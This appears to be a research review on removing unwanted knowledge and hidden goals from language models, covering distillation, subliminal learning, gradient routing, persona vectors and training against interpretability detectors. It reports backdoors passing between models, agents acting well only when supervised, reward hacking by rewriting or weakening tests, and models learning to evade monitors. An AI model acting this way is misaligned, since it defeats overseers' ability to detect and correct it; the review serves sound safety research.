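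When they retrained both on Korean text, the bilingual model regained the language quickly, while the English-only model learned it much more slowly. A third network, trained from random parameters to copy the same English-only outputs, was about as slow as the English-only model. All three had behaved almost identically before the retraining, but the bilingual model had kept much of what it needed for Korean. Belrose was therefore right that an old ability can survive after a model's behaviour changes, and that a fresh network can copy the new behaviour without acquiring the old ability.

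Developers who want to remove an ability don't normally have a second model that never learned it. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the model's Korean with standard methods, using labelled examples that amounted to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. They then trained a fresh network on the suppressed model's outputs. The fresh network resisted relearning Korean much better than the suppressed model, and in some cases nearly as well as a model that had never been trained on Korean.

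Better suppression made relearning harder. The aim of a second experiment was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The best method left 1.3% accuracy on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. Another method left 6.8% and 62%. A fresh network trained on that second model's outputs resisted relearning less than one trained on the best model's outputs, but more than the suppressed model itself.

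Training from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old network and repairing it. They replaced its parameters θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the old network to discard. They then trained the damaged network to copy the outputs it had produced before. A larger α made relearning harder but the repair more costly. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computation.

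The results were less clear on a model that Lee and colleagues had not pretrained themselves, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They tried to remove its knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The method made that knowledge harder to relearn, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by nearly 5% on average. They suspect they stopped the repair too early, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

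In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they wanted to remove and suppressed it before making the copy. A developer who feared an unknown goal couldn't do that. Training a copy would then remove the goal only if the teacher's outputs contained no trace of it.

### Traces in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's outputs can carry traces that no reader would notice, a phenomenon they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on these answers can become more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

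Cloud and colleagues explained this by assuming that the student and the teacher start from the same parameters. Suppose training then moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount d. For some unrelated input, let a be the list of slopes that says how the output changes with each parameter. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about a·d. If the student takes one gradient step of size η towards the teacher's output, its parameters move by

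η(a·d)a.

The dot product of this movement with d is η(a·d)², which can't be negative. So copying the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, never moves the student against the teacher's own change. If d was a gradient step that strengthened a liking for cats, the student's step will tend to strengthen that liking too. The guarantee holds only for small steps from a shared starting point. If the starting points differ, d no longer describes the difference between the two networks.

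Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student in this way. They trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students with the same base model then learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on number sequences that contained neither names nor French. The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with the female names from their training, and the students on 23.5%. Neither did so when the name was male.

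The backdoor also passed to the student when it was trained on only the numbers themselves, but the transfer was weaker and needed 50 times as much data. In another experiment, students trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at a chess task tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A developer who cleans a model's outputs and trains a copy of the same base model on them therefore can't assume that the copy will be free of the first model's hidden behaviour.

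Belrose's remedy uses a new network, and the first results suggested that this would work. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found that a teacher's liking for cats, dogs or tigers did not pass from an OLMo model to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues taught a model to count letters and passed some of that skill to a student with the same base, whose accuracy rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, about the same as its control, although it could learn the task well when trained on it directly.

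Nief and colleagues questioned whether the effect was robust even within one family of models. It was strongest when they trained a LoRA add-on of moderate size, and it vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also usually disappeared when the student model's general instructions differed between training and testing.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion. They used small models whose starting parameters and order of pretraining data they could vary separately. Each teacher had a favourite animal and wrote number sequences, and each student was trained on them. They counted the students that came to prefer their teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group did.

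| What teacher and student shared, from Tang and colleagues | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters and data order | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point greatly strengthens the effect, as the theory predicts, but isn't required. Preferences also passed between models of different sizes and designs, and between identical models when Tang and colleagues trained all the parameters. When the teacher scored text the student had written, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models.

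Their results with students early in pretraining are more encouraging for the remedy. A student taken after only 2,000 steps picked up almost nothing from a mature teacher, and students became able to do so between 2,000 and 4,000 steps. A fresh network might therefore be immune at first. But under Belrose's plan, it would keep learning from the teacher until it became a capable model, and it might lose that immunity along the way. The experiments don't directly test this, because all of Tang and colleagues' students had learned from ordinary text before learning from a teacher.

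The closest test comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained fresh networks entirely on a teacher's outputs. The networks did not pick up a language that had been suppressed in the teacher, which is good evidence that Belrose's remedy works when the unwanted thing is a large body of knowledge. But a preference can be much simpler, and a small bias in many outputs may be enough to pass it on. The decisive experiment would be to plant a hidden goal in a model, train a randomly initialized network only on that model's ordinary outputs, and then check whether the new network has the goal.

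Developers might also try to block hidden traits during distillation. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identifies and blocks a trait without anyone knowing in advance what it is. The experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model, and the method assumes that the teacher model expresses the trait consistently across tasks. A goal that affected behaviour only in rare circumstances would violate that assumption.

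## Using partial understanding to direct what training changes

Developers can roughly confine what a neural network learns about explosives to one small part of the network and then delete that part, which a chemistry teacher can't do with a pupil's brain. Since 2024, researchers have tested several methods that combine write access with a little knowledge of the network's internals or its training data. Belrose considered interpretability helpful but not necessary for good control, so it matters how much these methods' success depends on interpretability.

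### Choosing where knowledge goes

In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed setting some of the slopes to zero, depending on the example. A developer who doesn't want a model to know about viruses can reserve some neurons, let texts about viruses change only those neurons' parameters, and delete the neurons after training.

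Leaving out the texts about viruses is simpler than gradient routing, but gradient routing copes better when some of those texts go unlabelled. Suppose a network's answer to a question about viruses is a + b, where b belongs to the reserved part, and the right answer is 1. Both parameters start at 0, and the slope for each is a + b − 1. Labelled texts change only b, while unlabelled texts change both. If half the texts are unlabelled, b grows twice as fast as a, and training ends at a = 1/3 and b = 2/3. Deleting b cuts the answer to 1/3. If the developer had instead left out the labelled texts and trained a network without b on the rest, a would have reached 1.

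Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved part has learned from labelled texts, it also reduces errors on similar unlabelled ones, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. They saw signs of it in a language model with 303 million parameters, where training on the word "California" could act only through a single number in the middle layers. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not restricted training on those words.

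The method can damage other abilities. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments connected with viruses, such as "genome" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss more on ordinary text than on text relevant to biological weapons. They then repaired the model with a little ordinary training and tried to restore its knowledge of viruses with two examples. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the weapons-related text, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

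In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They let biology articles change only a small reserved part of each layer. They trained the model on a tenth of the other articles with that part switched off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it, and trained the whole network on the remaining articles.

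After the deletion, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data that were equally good at general subjects. Relearning the biology took 350 steps of further training, the same as after the strictest filtering. Relearning took only 50 steps after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. Masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 or 6%.

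Shilov and colleagues also measured how much of the knowledge they wanted to remove leaks into the rest of the network. They tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model while leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The model ended up with about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. The leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

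Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) took the idea further in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, with models of up to 5 billion parameters. They gave a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so that one training run could replace five. With half the labels missing, an 800-million-parameter model had the same loss on the removed subjects as an ordinary model given 60% of the training, compared with 85% for filtering. With complete labels, the method performed about as well as filtering at every size, though they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They don't know whether fine-tuning a model into a chatbot would preserve the separation.

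These developers all needed labels for some of the data, but they didn't need to know what any existing parameter did. They chose the reserved part before training, when the parameters were still random, and then used the gradient to give it a function.

### Keeping cheating in a removable part

Motives are harder to label than articles about biology, but Cloud and colleagues also tried routing on a simple agent that moved around a five-by-five grid. The grid contained a diamond, which the researchers wanted the agent to reach, and a ghost, which they didn't. They could only sometimes see which one it had reached, and the agent could tell when they would be able to see. When they penalised it for reaching ghosts they saw, it learned to avoid ghosts under supervision and to seek out nearby ones otherwise.

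With routing, each supervised visit to a diamond or a ghost changed only the module reserved for that destination. The researchers then used the diamond module alone, which worked about as well with 5% supervision as the other methods did with six times as much. In this tiny world, routing changed where the agent went even when nobody could check.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reward hacking in an 8-billion-parameter language model. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in code and return the test for its solution, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. A detector caught only tests that the model had rewritten to accept anything. When the researchers penalised those, the model stopped writing them, but on about 26% of attempts it deleted one of the puzzle's rules from the test instead. The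 detector missed this, so a developer relying on it would have thought the cheating had stopped.

Ward and colleagues then left the reward unchanged and used the detector only to choose which parameters to update. They added two sets of neurons to each layer. Flagged attempts changed only the first set, and the others changed both. They also trained the second set by itself on programming problems where cheating was impossible. Before they deleted the first set, the model wrote fake tests on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated, even in ways the detector couldn't detect. On a version of the puzzle where cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more than before training, as good as the best alternatives.

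They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions, half of which involved cheating, with labels for only a fifth of the cheating. When told to cheat on new tasks, this model never cheated, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30% of the time. Without that instruction, most of the methods led to little cheating, so this test didn't distinguish the methods well. They ran each method only once.

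The method often produces a model that is worse at the intended task than one trained with a penalty. It can also fail if the model cheats on every attempt, because then there are no honest attempts to reinforce. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which penalties backfire, so their results don't show how often that happens in practice.

### Supplying a trait so that the model doesn't learn it

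In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which require some knowledge of what is already inside the network. To find one for "evil", a developer collects answers written in an evil persona and answers written in a decent one. The developer then runs the model on both sets, averages its internal activity at each layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average activity on evil answers) − (average activity on decent answers).

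During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of v to the activity at one layer, then stops adding it after training. The finished model is no more evil than it was at first, and possibly less, because the addition supplies activity that the model would otherwise learn to produce. Suppose the model starts with an activity of 1 along this direction and fitting the training data requires 3. Ordinary training would raise the model's own activity to 3. If the developer adds 2, the total is already 3, so training leaves the model's own activity at 1. If the developer adds 4, the total is 5, so training lowers the model's own activity to −1.

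Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on malicious advice, such as instructions for wearing down someone's sense of reality, and then asked it new questions. Another language model rated how evil its answers were, from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 without the vector, 33.3 with the vector at their usual strength, and 2.8 at a much higher strength. A random vector of the same size as the usual one had almost no effect, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction.

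The protection also interfered with learning harmless habits. When every malicious answer was in capital letters, the unprotected model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, and the protected one wrote only 50.8%. Stronger protection blocked the capitals almost completely. The method barely reduced hallucination (made-up facts), with the score falling only from 99.3 to 86.0.

Steering a model along a direction can also change behaviour that nobody meant to affect. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for hallucination and flattery on three models. Scores on a general knowledge test moved by no more than 2.1 percentage points as they increased the steering strength. But with the hallucination vector, one model's rate of complying with harmful requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4% on one benchmark, while the hallucination scores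 of all three models stayed at 70 or above. With the flattery vector, another model's compliance rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on the same benchmark and fell slightly on a different one. Someone checking only the trait and the model's general knowledge would have missed these changes in compliance.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared defenses and found that adding an evil vector during training worked very well to stop the effects of narrow bad training from spreading when models learned from written examples. But in reinforcement learning, it could prevent the model from learning its task at all.

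### Blocking a concept

Casademunt and colleagues' concept ablation fine-tuning, also from 2025, removes a direction instead of adding one. Researchers first use statistical tools to find directions in the model's activity, then work out what each one represents and choose those that look unwanted. If d is such a direction, with length 1, they replace the activity h during fine-tuning with

h − (h·d)d.

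If h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The first number no longer affects the output, so its slope is zero and the model has to learn the task some other way. The researchers remove the block after training.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the method reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, measured on questions outside the training task, about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the method had a better balance of benefits and drawbacks on those two models, but notes that people have to interpret the directions again for each model.

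Concept ablation doesn't always work so well. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that it only modestly reduced the biases that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activity.

Training can also produce a behaviour despite a partial block. In one experiment, Grant and colleagues removed the part of the gradient that pointed along the evil direction at every layer, but did not alter the activity itself. The model still became about as evil as it did without the block, scoring 89.6 instead of 90.0. It presumably learned the behaviour through other directions.

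### Training against a detector

This is the root of the main objection to using interpretability in training. Suppose a network stores a bad plan as two numbers, h1 and h2. Its task requires h1 + h2 = 1, and a detector reads only h1. The developer penalises whatever the detector finds, so the loss is

(h1 + h2 − 1)²/2 + 0.1·h1²/2.

Training starts at (1, 0), where the detector detects the whole plan, and ends at (0, 1), where the loss is zero. The plan is as strong as it was at the start, but the detector no longer detects any of it.

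Yudkowsky stated the objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz later called training on interpretability "The Most Forbidden Technique", because developers would lose their means of noticing misbehaviour when they most needed it. Byrnes quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* and agrees with them about language models.

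Experiments show that models can learn to evade a detector used in their training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models penalised by an internal detector first exploited the detector's existing mistakes and later shifted their internal activity to evade it, even though the detector affected them only through the reward.

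However, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that the damage depends on the training method. Training on comparisons between answers kept the detector informative, while another method let the model partly evade it. In both cases, new detectors trained afterwards were highly accurate. The experiment couldn't establish whether the toxic reasoning had gone or the model had only stopped expressing it.

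Nanda, who worked on concept ablation, defends this research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He points out that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's outputs but not on its internals. He also argues that gradient descent usually finds the easiest solution, so if a model can do its task well without the unwanted concept, a block only has to make evasion harder than the good alternative. The block has to withstand much more pressure when cheating is the only way to succeed. He worries more about repeatedly retraining the detector during training, which might produce a model that no detector of that kind could read.

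Critics answered that developers need interpretability as a test the model has never trained on, just as an exam is useless once pupils have seen the questions. One critic predicted that companies would adopt any useful method unless someone had first proved that it makes the evidence unreliable. Nanda replied that breaking one tool need not break the others, and that no one has yet shown that interpretability can serve as a reliable final test. Both sides could be right about different tools. A company that trains against one detector needs evidence that the tools it keeps for testing still work.

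Another answer is to stop training from changing whatever the detector reads. Byrnes thinks the brain does something like this. A person can feel compassion just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must in some sense read beliefs. But he argues that rewards update desires, while beliefs are updated separately, based on what happens, so there is no direct pressure to hide the friend's suffering from the reward system. He concedes that evading the reward system by chance could still earn a reward and become a habit. A commenter suggested using gradient routing to copy this separation, though nobody knows whether a language model has distinct parameters for beliefs and desires.

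*Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a system that trains a model using rewards computed from the features of the original model, which stays unchanged. The system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model becoming less prone to hallucinate. Most of the rest came from inserting corrections into the model's answers as it wrote them.

Goodfire proposes splitting the gradient into meaningful components and choosing which ones to apply. *goodfire and training on interpretability* notes that this differs from penalising the model for what a detector flags, but leaves open whether the difference is enough. The best evidence that such a difference can matter comes from Ward and colleagues, who used the same detector for a penalty and for routing and found that only the penalty taught the model to evade it.

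### Access or understanding?

Each of these methods depends on altering a network while it learns, which supports Belrose and Pope's claim that this access is valuable. The most successful experiments also required little understanding of the network. Gradient routing needs labels for some examples. In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, the best defence overall was to mix in good examples that were much harder for misaligned models to predict than for an aligned one. Choosing examples this way requires no knowledge of what any part of the network represents.

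Persona vectors give the critics a better case. Grant and colleagues could add any vector, but only some gave useful protection. They showed some understanding by using the gradient to predict, before training, that the evil vector would protect against flattery and that the flattery vector would do little against evil. Yet a persona vector is only the difference between two averages, and its unplanned effects on refusals show how much it leaves out. Goodfire, which sells interpretability, calls training "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket" because developers can't foresee how their choices will affect the result.

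The evidence favours the optimists on traits that developers can name, since a rough label or direction often gives real control, but it favours the critics on hidden goals, because every method here requires someone to know what to look for. Absorption narrows that gap by catching cases that resemble the labelled ones. Ward and colleagues warn that it can fail when undetected cheating differs too much from the cheating their detector flags. A developer who checked the finished model with the same detector would not see the failure.
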